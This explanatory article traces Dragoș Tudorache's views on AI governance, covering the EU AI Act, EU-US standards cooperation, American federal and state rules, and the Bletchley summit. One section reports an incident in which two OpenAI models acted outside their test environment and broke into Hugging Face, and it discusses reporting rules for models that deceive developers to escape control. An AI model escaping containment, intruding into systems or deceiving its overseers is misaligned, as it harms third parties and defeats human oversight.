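# Dragoș Tudorache on global AI governance, the AI Safety Summits and transatlantic cooperation

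## Shared values and standards, different laws: Tudorache's model of cooperation

Dragoș Tudorache is a Romanian lawyer and liberal politician who helped write the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. He and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, were the European Parliament's co-rapporteurs for the Act, which means they led the Parliament's work on it and negotiated it with the EU's national governments. While the Act was still a draft, Tudorache also argued that democracies should cooperate on AI by agreeing on values and technical standards and accepting that their laws will differ. A technical standard is an agreed specification for building, testing or documenting a system, which companies can follow whichever country's law applies to them.

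Tudorache became a judge in the Romanian city of Galați in 1997 and surprised his colleagues by leaving the bench after three years, as Burcă reported in *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism* (2026). He then led legal departments for international missions in Kosovo, joined the European Commission, and served in the Romanian government between 2015 and 2017 as head of the prime minister's chancellery, minister of communications and minister of the interior, according to a biography from MIT Technology Review. Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU's regulation of AI* traces his interest in AI to 2015 and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He won a seat in the European Parliament in 2019, sat on its delegation for relations with the United States, and chaired its special committee on AI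 (AIDA). In 2024 he joined the staff of Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the Commission, according to his European Internet Forum profile. He is a diplomatic adviser there, and his files include relations with the US and China. He therefore made his earlier statements as an elected legislator and has spoken since 2024 as a Commission adviser.

### The Act and the transatlantic council

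Tudorache explained the draft Act to an American audience at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in a conversation that CSIS published as *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*. Romanians of DC (2022) listed an event with the same title for 19 September 2022. The transcript is consistent with that date, since Tudorache mentions the Czech presidency of the Council, which ran through the second half of that year.

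Tudorache asked listeners to imagine a pyramid of risk. At the bottom he put 80 to 90 percent of all AI, which would carry no new duties. Above that are applications such as deepfakes, where the Act requires some transparency. Next come high-risk systems, in sectors the Commission listed in an annex so that the list could change with the technology. Their makers have to document them, enter them in a European database and explain to users how they work. At the top are uses the Act bans, such as subliminal manipulation. He also put real-time facial recognition in public spaces there, with exceptions for the police that he expected to cause a long argument. Lawmakers later added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies adapt to many tasks. Those duties became enforceable in August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable.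 What's going to change?* (2026).

The Commission proposes EU laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settle a position on the proposal and then negotiate a common version. In September 2022 neither had settled its position on the AI Act, so Tudorache could still change the text when he spoke in Washington about staying close to Europe's partners. He hoped for a deal by the end of 2023, and the negotiators reached one that December.

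The main channel between Brussels and Washington on such questions was the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for EU commissioners and US cabinet secretaries. The idea was European, and CEPA (2024), another Washington think tank, recounts that the first Trump administration ignored the invitation. The two sides set up the council under President Biden in June 2021 and held its first meeting in Pittsburgh that autumn. Csernatoni explains in *Towards Strengthening the Transatlantic Tech Diplomacy* that one of its ten working groups covered technology standards and had a subgroup for AI.

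### Values, laws and standards

Gregory Allen, who ran the AI governance project at CSIS, suggested to Tudorache that the EU would probably legislate first and that the US and Japan would go about it differently, and asked him what was worth having in common.

Tudorache thought "the fundamentals need to be aligned", and he believed this had already happened through the TTC. He defined the shared values largely by contrast with governments that use AI to control citizens and sort them into boxes for the state's own purposes. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic would also develop their applications to similar technical standards, and "the overall objectives are going to be met". He said the laws in between "cannot converge because we simply have different traditions", as Americans do not share the European impulse to rush to legislate.

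Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act classes this software as high-risk, so the company must test and document it before selling it in Europe. An American employer may want the same assurance even though no federal AI law requires it. If both sides accept one method for measuring how often the software wrongly rejects women and men, the company can run the test once and show the result to both a European regulator and a customer in Ohio. Avoiding a second test is roughly the saving Tudorache had in mind.

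Tudorache wanted to extend the cooperation beyond Europe and the US. He said that Japan, Australia, India and South Korea "share the bedrock", and that Europe and the US would have to find a way to open the TTC's work on standards to them and create a form of governance for it, though he did not say what form. He also seems to have become less ambitious over the preceding year. In a statement on the Pittsburgh meeting, carried by IEU Monitoring, he had asked for a parliamentary arm of the TTC in which Congress and the European Parliament would do structured work on "regulatory convergence". By September 2022 he had ruled out convergence of the laws, though he continued to meet US lawmakers. He did not explain the difference, and he may have meant convergence more loosely in 2021.

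Much of this thinking had already appeared in AIDA's work. The committee began work in September 2020, and the full Parliament adopted its final report on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was the report's lead author. In it, MEPs warned that others, often undemocratic governments, might develop future technical standards without Europe. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), they concluded that international standards need closer coordination with like-minded democracies. Tudorache, as chair, welcomed this position, saying in a comment reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2022) that the committee "did not shy away from taking geopolitical sides".

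However, the report's position on standards does not fit easily with his model. In the committee's text, which the European Parliament (2022) published before the vote, MEPs called for "regulatory coordination and convergence with international partners". Twenty paragraphs later, they wrote that international standards can be a useful reference but that the EU "should prioritise developing its own". A European standard that other democracies then adopt would be consistent with both passages, but one that Europe and the US write together, with compromises on each side, would be consistent only with the first.

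### A different Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad through their adoption by companies and governments. The standard example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which Europe wrote to suit its own needs and which led firms and legislators elsewhere to change their own rules and practices. Many in Brussels expected the AI Act to spread the same way. AIDA's report reflects some of this expectation in a passage on the "first-mover advantage" of writing the world's first AI law.

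Tudorache told CSIS that Europeans had to look at the Brussels effect differently this time. If they wanted their model to inspire others, they had to bring it closer to their partners' thinking while still designing it. The argument is partly tactical, since a country can more easily borrow a law whose terms it already uses. It also follows from his model of cooperation, because two systems of law cannot refer to the same standards if they disagree about what the standards are for. He also wanted a central European body to prevent national regulators from interpreting the same rules differently, as they had with the GDPR.

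His test case was the definition of AI. The Commission's draft of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique listed in an annex and could, for objectives set by humans, generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The annex listed machine learning, methods based on logic and stored knowledge, and statistical methods, including search and optimisation. Because much ordinary software uses statistics and optimisation, critics complained, as Tudorache put it, that the Commission had more or less tried to define software in general.

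MEPs disagreed over the remedy. Some accepted a broad definition because the lists of banned and high-risk uses would narrow the Act's reach. Others wanted a tight definition so that companies could tell in advance whether the Act applied to them. Tudorache wanted to stay as close as possible to the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, because this would "serve the purpose of convergence". AIDA's report had recommended the same source. The OECD's 2019 text described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, with varying levels of autonomy. It did not list techniques. Of the countries on Tudorache's list, the US, Japan, South Korea and Australia belong to the OECD, but India does not.

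In November 2023, a few weeks before negotiators finished the Act, the OECD revised its definition. The revision allowed objectives to be explicit or implicit, added "content" to the list of outputs, and specified that the system "infers" from its input how to produce them. The final Act follows this text almost word for word in Article 3 and omits the Commission's annex of techniques. The verb "infers" now separates AI from other software. According to a recital, the definition should leave out systems that only carry out rules written by people.

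Here Tudorache got the agreement he had asked for, although his model did not predict it in the law itself, which includes definitions. But the agreement was limited. The definition in Article 3 determines whether a program counts as AI, but not what its maker must do, so American and European regulators could use identical wording and still impose completely different obligations.

### What the TTC did about standards

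Ten weeks after the CSIS talk, the EU and the US adopted a plan for the part of the model that Tudorache thought most practical. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) is dated 1 December, and ministers endorsed it at their third meeting four days later. According to Csernatoni, the two sides committed to developing shared terms and building a common repository of trustworthiness metrics and risk-management methods. They also hoped to inform joint work in international standards bodies.

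The TTC was never meant to write standards itself. Officials from the Commission and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presented the roadmap to companies and campaigners, and the European Commission's summary of the event, *TTC Working Group 1* (2023), states that "Retaining full autonomy, TTC will not produce standards". It schedules the shared hub of metrics for "the longer term". Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, considered the council important but thought its non-binding nature limited what it could achieve.

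The two sides first agreed on vocabulary, issuing a list of 65 AI terms with shared definitions in May 2023. That year, ministers also began work in the council on a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, which then moved to the G7. At the sixth meeting, in April 2024, they planned work with the US AI Safety Institute on tools, methodologies and benchmarks for evaluating AI models, Eunews (2024) reported. In their joint statement, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), they backed "rights-respecting international technical standards". These results are real but modest, amounting to a glossary and an agreement to do more.

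The sixth meeting was the last before Donald Trump returned to office. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), says the council improved the exchange of information and produced a common approach to AI terminology, but that its successes were limited. At least one more meeting should have taken place by early 2025, according to the analysis. It predicts that Washington will most likely ignore the council until it stops operating, without either side formally ending it.

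In what appears to be an older staff list for Séjourné's office, the European Commission includes the Trade and Technology Council among Tudorache's files. In the version online in October 2026, the Commission lists "Relations with third countries, USA and China" among his duties and no longer mentions the council.

By October 2026 the shared values also looked less secure. That month Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, acknowledged that Washington opposed international regulation of AI but promised to keep seeking an agreement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

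### Whether standards can stay shared when laws diverge

The TTC declined for political reasons, and a friendlier administration might have kept it going, so its decline does not settle whether Tudorache's idea was sound. The harder problem is that a technical standard serves a different function in each legal system.

In the US, NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary and covers any AI system. In the EU, the Commission asks European standards bodies to write standards for the Act's requirements. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty. The standards matter even more because most makers of high-risk systems may check their own compliance against them, an arrangement that Tudorache defended at CSIS as less of a burden on business. Whoever writes the standards decides, in practice, much of what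 the law requires, so a legislature has good reason not to hand that decision to a joint committee with a foreign government.

Consumer advocates raised this concern early. *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) uses the word "bias" as its example. It warns that the TTC might define the word before elected legislators had finished their work, and that too narrow a definition might miss kinds of discrimination that EU law addresses. The paper recommends leaving such definitions to domestic legislators. This objection challenges a central assumption of Tudorache's model, that standards are technical and people with different laws can still agree on them. A test for bias requires decisions about which groups to compare and how large a gap counts as a failure, and the laws differ on those questions.

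The word "risk" raises the same difficulty. The main international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, deals largely with risks to the organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. European standards bodies have therefore been drafting a separate standard for the Act, but progress has been slow. The Commission gave the delay in standards as a reason when it proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) explains that the Parliament approved the resulting simplifications in June 2026 while keeping the Act's risk-based approach. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved them the same month.

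Some technical methods can still be shared. Engineers in two countries can use the same procedure for measuring a model's error rate, or the same format for recording where its training data came from, even if only one of the countries requires it. Companies that sell in both markets have an interest in keeping these methods common, and they can do so without a council of ministers. Such agreement is worth having, but it is narrower than what Tudorache described in Washington. In his account, common standards would make up for the laws that Europe and America would never share.

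## Would the United States arrive at similar rules? Tudorache and Congress

In September 2022 Tudorache said at CSIS that European and American laws on AI "cannot converge". Over the next year, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Congress started to take an interest in AI. Tudorache then returned to Washington and predicted that American rules would end up close to Europe's.

### From McNerney's caucus to Schumer's forums

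Tudorache approached Congress in 2021 through Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat with a doctorate in mathematics who co-chaired the informal Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. He wanted to know how American policymakers thought AI would affect workers, industry and society. Both men recalled the contact two years later in Roll Call's *Europe’s approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US*. McNerney remembered a "tremendous amount of interest" among members and their staff, but said that attendance at caucus meetings fell sharply after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Tudorache said that the circle of informed lawmakers in Brussels grew as he arranged briefings for his colleagues, while in Washington it "remained that handful" until ChatGPT came out.

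In November 2021 Tudorache led six MEPs from his AI committee, AIDA, on a four-day visit to Washington. Afterwards he said they had concentrated on "identifying areas of potential regulatory convergence", according to Mangin's *Delegation of MEPs to Washington reiterate need for human-centric regulation*. Table.Media's *AIDA chairman sees opportunities in TTC for common AI standards* (2021) reports that he also came home convinced that common standards were central to the Trade and Technology Council, even though the two sides set standards differently. Both reports give the visitors' view of the trip. The following September, in the same week as his CSIS talk, he met American companies off the record. According to the invitation to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Roundtable on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act with MEP Dragos Tudorache* (2022), they would discuss where the EU's plans might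 cause friction with the United States.

By September 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, was working on AI with fellow senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Todd Young and Mike Rounds, both Republicans. He had also begun a series of closed forums with company heads and other experts. Tudorache briefed the four senators' staff and met officials at the White House and the State Department. He told Axios that month that on earlier trips he had not always felt "fully understood or heard up on the Hill", but that he now found "a driving energy in Congress that I never saw before". He thought the change had come in the previous nine months. He also said he did not want to sound arrogant, but that Schumer's group was having the conversations Europeans had held three years earlier.

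The visit won him praise in a March 2024 Washington Post opinion column, which called him "the smartest politician on AI" and argued that US authorities would probably copy much of Europe's approach, according to Romania Insider. Schumer was less enthusiastic. He had said after his forum with company heads that the EU had moved too fast and that the US should be cautious.

### The prediction and its premises

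When Axios asked Tudorache about Schumer's remark, he guessed that in the United States "the end result will not be very different from ours". He said the form might differ. The EU had written a horizontal law, which covers AI across the whole economy, while Americans might prefer a sectoral approach, with separate rules for banks, hospitals or cars.

Tudorache's argument starts from the claim that Europe had examined the same questions earlier, which is true, since AIDA began its work three years before Schumer's forums. It also depends on people who study these questions arriving at similar answers, and for this he relied on the experience with social media. The EU had expected a voluntary code on misinformation to be enough, he said, and concluded six or seven years later that "hard rules are necessary". American lawmakers were saying they did not want to repeat their own failure to regulate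 social media. If both sides had learned the same lesson, both would legislate on the same risks.

The second premise is much weaker than the first. Two legislatures can agree that a lending algorithm may discriminate and still disagree about whether its maker should prove otherwise before selling it or answer for it in court afterwards. They also have different interests, since most of the companies that would pay to comply are American. The social media parallel can also support the opposite forecast. By 2023 Congress had debated online privacy for years without passing a general privacy law like Europe's GDPR. State legislatures had acted instead, beginning with California in 2018. That record suggested that federal AI bills would stall while the number of state laws grew.

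Tudorache's 2023 prediction is compatible with what he had said in 2022 if he meant first that the legal texts would differ and later that the protection they gave would be similar. But "similar" could cover almost anything, including a system of voluntary standards and lawsuits. He told Axios, however, that the White House's voluntary commitments from AI companies would not suffice and that he understood them as a temporary measure, so he was predicting binding rules.

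### The critics

Tudorache answered Schumer, "I disagree we moved too fast, I think we moved just in time." Later delays to the rules for high-risk systems partly support Schumer's view. Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline for the Act's technical standards in April 2025 and another that August, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service. Lawmakers had set dates for the duties before the tools for meeting them existed, and later had to move the dates.

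Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer scientist who led an informal group on AI in the House, objected to sorting AI by risk. He said anyone outside the low-risk category would need "a permission slip from the government to use AI", and he wondered whether a company that retrained its model would need a new one. The permission slip claim overstates what the Act requires, since most makers of high-risk systems may check their own compliance, though some need an outside assessor. His question about retraining was a good one, because under the final text a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the maker planned for the change in the original assessment.

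McNerney raised a problem that Europe has still not solved. He told Roll Call that the Act left out "who are we going to sue when there's a problem". Tudorache had spoken to CSIS about liability moving along the chain of companies that build a product, but he was describing who must comply with the Act, not who pays an injured person. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability to cover compensation, but withdrew it just after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, as CEPA notes. A 2024 EU law on defective products covers software, so someone injured by a faulty AI product can claim against its maker. The law offers little to a person who loses a job or a loan because of a biased system.

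The argument resumed in October 2026. After incidents in which AI agents caused trouble before they went on sale, Benifei, Tudorache's former co-rapporteur, argued for new European liability rules in the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with Jahangir (2026). The centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree among themselves about such rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

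Gregory Allen of CSIS thought the Act regulated the wrong thing. For most of the previous decade, a system that recognised cats could do nothing else, so lawmakers could reasonably write rules for each use. But ChatGPT could write a screenplay or, as he put it, "dispense medical advice". Tudorache had described the older approach to Allen in 2022, saying that the producer of general-purpose code was "regulation free" until somebody gave the code a risky purpose.

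The Parliament changed course on this point before it voted in June 2023. Some MEPs wanted to leave generative AI out of the law, and others wanted to classify all of it as high-risk. They compromised on duties that would apply to foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models, regardless of how they are used. Developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, design their models to prevent illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data. OpenAI and Google had lobbied against the high-risk label, arguing that the danger lay in misuse. Tudorache told Axios that he had "heard all possible arguments" and that Europe could not afford to leave these models out, "whether the big companies like it or not".

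The final Act partly answers Allen by regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities, so their developers have duties before anyone chooses a use. But the rules for high-risk systems still depend on the purpose for which a maker offers its product. If someone asks a general chatbot for medical advice, the detailed rules for medical AI will usually not apply unless its maker offered it as a medical device.

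Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who later advised the AI company Mistral, feared that by legislating first, Europe would lose the chance to agree on a common framework with its partners. Tudorache also wanted a common framework and had tried to achieve one by bringing the draft close to the partners' thinking. The objection also depends on the partners having been willing to negotiate if Europe had waited, and the US Congress never produced a general AI bill that Europe could have matched.

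### The Act's duties for frontier models in December 2026

Every developer of a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. In practice, these are frontier models, the most capable of their time. Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires their developers to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. The risks include harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

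These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

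The amendments of June 2026 did not change this timetable, but they postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products, such as toys, from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The amendments also added a ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

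### What Washington and the states did

The energy that had reassured Tudorache produced little legislation. When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, members of Congress from both parties spoke of renewed urgency, according to George Washington University's *Europe’s AI Act Draws Attention to Congress’ Timeline for Action* (2023). Schumer's group published its road map in May 2024, after nine forums and talks with more than 150 experts. *How Washington Missed the Boat on AI Regulation* (2024) criticises the road map for offering few specifics beyond $32 billion a year for AI innovation, and for leaving regulation to unnamed "relevant committees". By December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

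The second Trump administration then turned against Europe's rules as well. Seven MEPs visited Washington in February 2025 to defend them, and Anna Cavazzini, a German Green, told Axios (2025) that the administration was "fully going after the EU's tech regulation". The administration's threats included tariffs. *Trump II vs. Digital Governance* (Velliet, 2026) calls the campaign a crusade. Meyer (2025) reported in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that Benifei and other lawmakers who had worked on the Act warned the Commission in March 2025 against weakening it under American pressure. Some resistance in Congress did not depend on the president. Jeff Le, a technology policy consultant, told News From The States he had heard from lawmakers in both parties that they did not want another country's laws to decide American rules.

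In 2026 the same administration began to intervene in the release of frontier models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls, laws meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign hands, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the combination as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licence requirement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed to Axios that officials had reviewed his company's Astra model and noted that the process was voluntary: "But we of course did it." The same article, *EU tech chief* (2026), reports that the White House does not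 plan to publish the framework. Obernolte's phrase "permission slip" fairly describes what Anthropic needed from Washington that June.

Binding public rules came from the states. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. In 2028, Illinois will also become the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. European contacts with American legislators have also shifted toward the states. State lawmakers toured Paris and Brussels in December 2025 to discuss AI rules, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*.

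Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, sees these developments as a sign that the two systems are converging. She told Axios in September 2026 that American safeguards often come through court cases and state laws but address "very similar concerns". She has an interest in saying so because she defends a law that Washington attacks, but the two systems do resemble each other on frontier models.

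Tudorache's prediction therefore came partly true. He expected Congress to act and thought it might regulate sector by sector. The states acted instead, and their laws apply to a model's developer whatever sector uses the model. The three state laws resemble the Act only in their frontier-model duties, which were missing from the pyramid of risks he presented in Washington in 2022. They contain nothing like the Act's rules for AI in hiring, lending or education, which were the core of that pyramid.

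### One incident under three laws

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such an incident shows how much the new laws agree.

| Law | What the developer publishes | Whom it tells after an incident, and when | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | The AI Office, "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
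| California SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework | The state, within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |

The developer first has to decide whether the event is a serious incident, which the AI Act defines by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that the victim quickly contains might not qualify. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific and gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. According to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories also promise to have a process for tracking incidents before one happens.

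California's definition is narrower in that a developer who loses control of a model must report this only when someone has died or been hurt. It is broader in that the developer must also report a model that deceives it in order to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. So a break-in without injuries might go unreported in California unless the models had also deceived their developer. The same doubt would arise in New York, which based much of its final text on California's but set a shorter reporting deadline.

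The American states require more openness than the EU before anything goes wrong. A Californian can read a developer's safety framework, while Article 55 gives the public no right to see the equivalent European documents. European regulators have stronger powers afterwards, because they can demand access to the model and restrict its sale.

These powers came too late for the Hugging Face incident because enforcement began only on 2 August. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

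### Tudorache on the United States since 2024

Tudorache, by then a Commission adviser, contrasted Europe with the United States in an online conversation with young people that Burcă published in May 2026. He said Europeans had to choose between clear rules and trust in companies' codes of conduct and voluntary compliance, the model the United States promotes today. He thought people should feel safer in Europe because the algorithms on its market come with guarantees and anyone harmed by an algorithm can seek redress.

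In 2023 Tudorache thought American reliance on voluntary promises was a stopgap, but by 2026 he was describing it as the American model. That was a fair account of federal policy a few weeks before the June order, but it left out California's law, which had been in force since January. His confidence about redress is also in tension with the Commission's withdrawal of the liability directive in 2025.

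## A world summit on very powerful AI: the 2023 letter, Bletchley Park and the UN

On 17 April 2023 Tudorache, Benifei and ten other MEPs asked world leaders to hold a summit on "very powerful" AI, meaning general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT. All twelve were working on the AI Act, and the Parliament voted on its version that June. They came from five of the Parliament's seven political groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR. The letter's heading, "A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament", made it look more official than it was, because only the twelve had signed it.

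### What the MEPs asked for

The signatories conceded that the draft AI Act, which dealt with particular high-risk uses, did not fit the new systems. They thought general-purpose AI needed a "complementary set of preliminary rules", and they promised to add rules for foundation models to the Act themselves. They needed other people to act on the rest of the letter.

The MEPs asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and President Biden to convene a "high-level global Summit" where leaders would agree on preliminary principles for the development, control and deployment of very powerful AI. They wanted the heads of the TTC, the EU-US forum on trade and technology, to settle a first agenda at their next meeting. They also wanted the European Parliament and the US Congress involved, because legislators would have to turn the principles into law. They asked companies and laboratories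 to make their models safer, be much more open with regulators, and promise to keep control of what they were building.

The MEPs called on democracies to consider how to govern and oversee very powerful AI, and invited other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to show restraint. Reuters' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control ‘very powerful’ AI* (2023) did not make this distinction and reported that the letter urged both groups to do both things. The distinction weakens the proposal, because China's government had little reason to hold back under rules it had no part in writing, particularly while American companies carried on.

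### The answer to the pause letter

A month earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, had called for a six-month pause in developing systems more capable than OpenAI's latest. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 other technology figures signed it. The MEPs "took note" of the proposed pause but neither supported nor expressly rejected it. They shared some of the institute's concerns, disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", and endorsed what they took to be its core message, the need for "significant political attention". Reuters misquoted this as a stronger demand for "political action".

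It was a generous reading of the institute's letter, whose main demand was the pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, did not seem to mind. "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing," he told Reuters. He added that a key goal had been to get more people talking about policy and regulation.

Tudorache took the more distant dangers more seriously than his co-rapporteur, Benifei, did. In the June debate on the Act, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), Benifei told MEPs that they had worked on existing risks rather than future ones. Tudorache said a year later, on the One Decision podcast episode *Iran, Surprise UK Elections, AI* (2024), that both everyday and existential risks had drawn him to the subject. He also shared the concern of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI might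 outsmart people within a few years and escape their control.

Richard Dearlove, a former head of MI6 who co-hosts the podcast, compared the problem to the disarmament talks at the end of the Cold War and suggested building technical limits into the most advanced systems. Tudorache agreed. He said governments should prepare to identify a point beyond which "we cannot allow the technology to pass", or can do so only in a controlled environment. He did not know whether that point was one year away or four, but he was sure ChatGPT had not reached it.

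This is a larger demand than the six-month pause, so Tudorache disagreed with the institute mostly about timing. However, he tied the limit to AI reaching a "level of consciousness", which is a problem. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and a system could help someone build a biological weapon without being conscious. To enforce such a limit, governments would need to define it by something they can measure.

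### Bletchley Park

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There is no evidence that the MEPs' letter led to it. Von der Leyen attended as a guest, and Biden sent his vice-president, Kamala Harris (Taylor Wessing, 2023). Britain set the summit's five objectives itself, not through the TTC, where it had no seat.

The legislators did not get the role the MEPs had wanted for them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of participating organisations, includes the European Commission but not the European Parliament or Congress. No record shows that Tudorache attended the Bletchley summit. Tudorache (2023) posted a European Internet Forum notice for a Brussels event on global regulatory cooperation, scheduled for 8 November, six days after the summit ended. The notice mentions work at the OECD, the G7, the G20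 and the UN.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people fail to control them, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They committed to building a shared scientific understanding of these risks and developing "respective risk-based policies", wording that left each government to decide its own policy. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

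The Declaration's principles, for example that AI should be safe, human-centric and trustworthy, are too general for a legislator to do much with. The governments did not agree on a test that a model must pass, a limit on what companies may build, or a body to check either. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology minister, had told AFP that the summit "isn't designed to produce a blueprint for global legislation", in a report carried by The Jordan Times. The twelve MEPs had used the same word in their letter, suggesting that the AI Act could be a blueprint for other countries.

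The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants also discussed much stronger measures. Several wanted to give voluntary commitments a legal footing in due course. One suggested presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. The developer would have to get the model through a series of "gates" before releasing it, though governments might apply this rule only to models above a certain level of capability. Others proposed that governments test models early in training, or set standards for how often a machine may fail or surprise its users. A capability threshold would have provided a way to measure the limit Tudorache later suggested. The participants left all these proposals for the next summits.

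The summit came closest to what the letter asked for on openness from laboratories. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published their safety policies a few days beforehand. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and a group of companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of this work. But the governments promised only to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and a company that withdrew would have faced no penalty.

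Meanwhile, Tudorache was negotiating the part of the letter that the MEPs had promised to deliver themselves. About a week before Bletchley, he was asked whether the rules for foundation models might drop out of the AI Act. "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears," he told Fleming-Jones (2023), in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*. He said the open question was which models to cover, and negotiators were looking for technical criteria. The final Act contains duties for these models, and this was the only part of the letter that became binding law.

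### A club of democracies or a universal forum

Tudorache's letter gave democracies the lead, which was consistent with his earlier statements. In Washington in 2022 he had hoped for a model "befitting for all of the democracies", according to the CSIS transcript. In the June 2023 debate he presented the Act's definition of AI as a starting point for a vocabulary that "the democratic world" could share. He also said "That's what China does, not us" about practices he wanted to keep out of Europe, such as mass surveillance and social scoring.

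Many British Conservatives made a similar argument before Bletchley. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to reconsider China's invitation and stressing the need to work with allies. A smaller group also has practical advantages, because governments that trust one another can share security test results, and those with similar ideas about rights can agree on specifics.

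Jonathan Berry, the British minister for AI, replied that the summit would cover safety, not advances in the technology, which Britain would share only with allies. "This is about ensuring the safety of our species," he said, according to City AM's *UK minister*. This distinction is harder to keep in practice than he suggested, because an official who knows exactly how a model failed a test for cyberattacks also knows something about how to carry one out.

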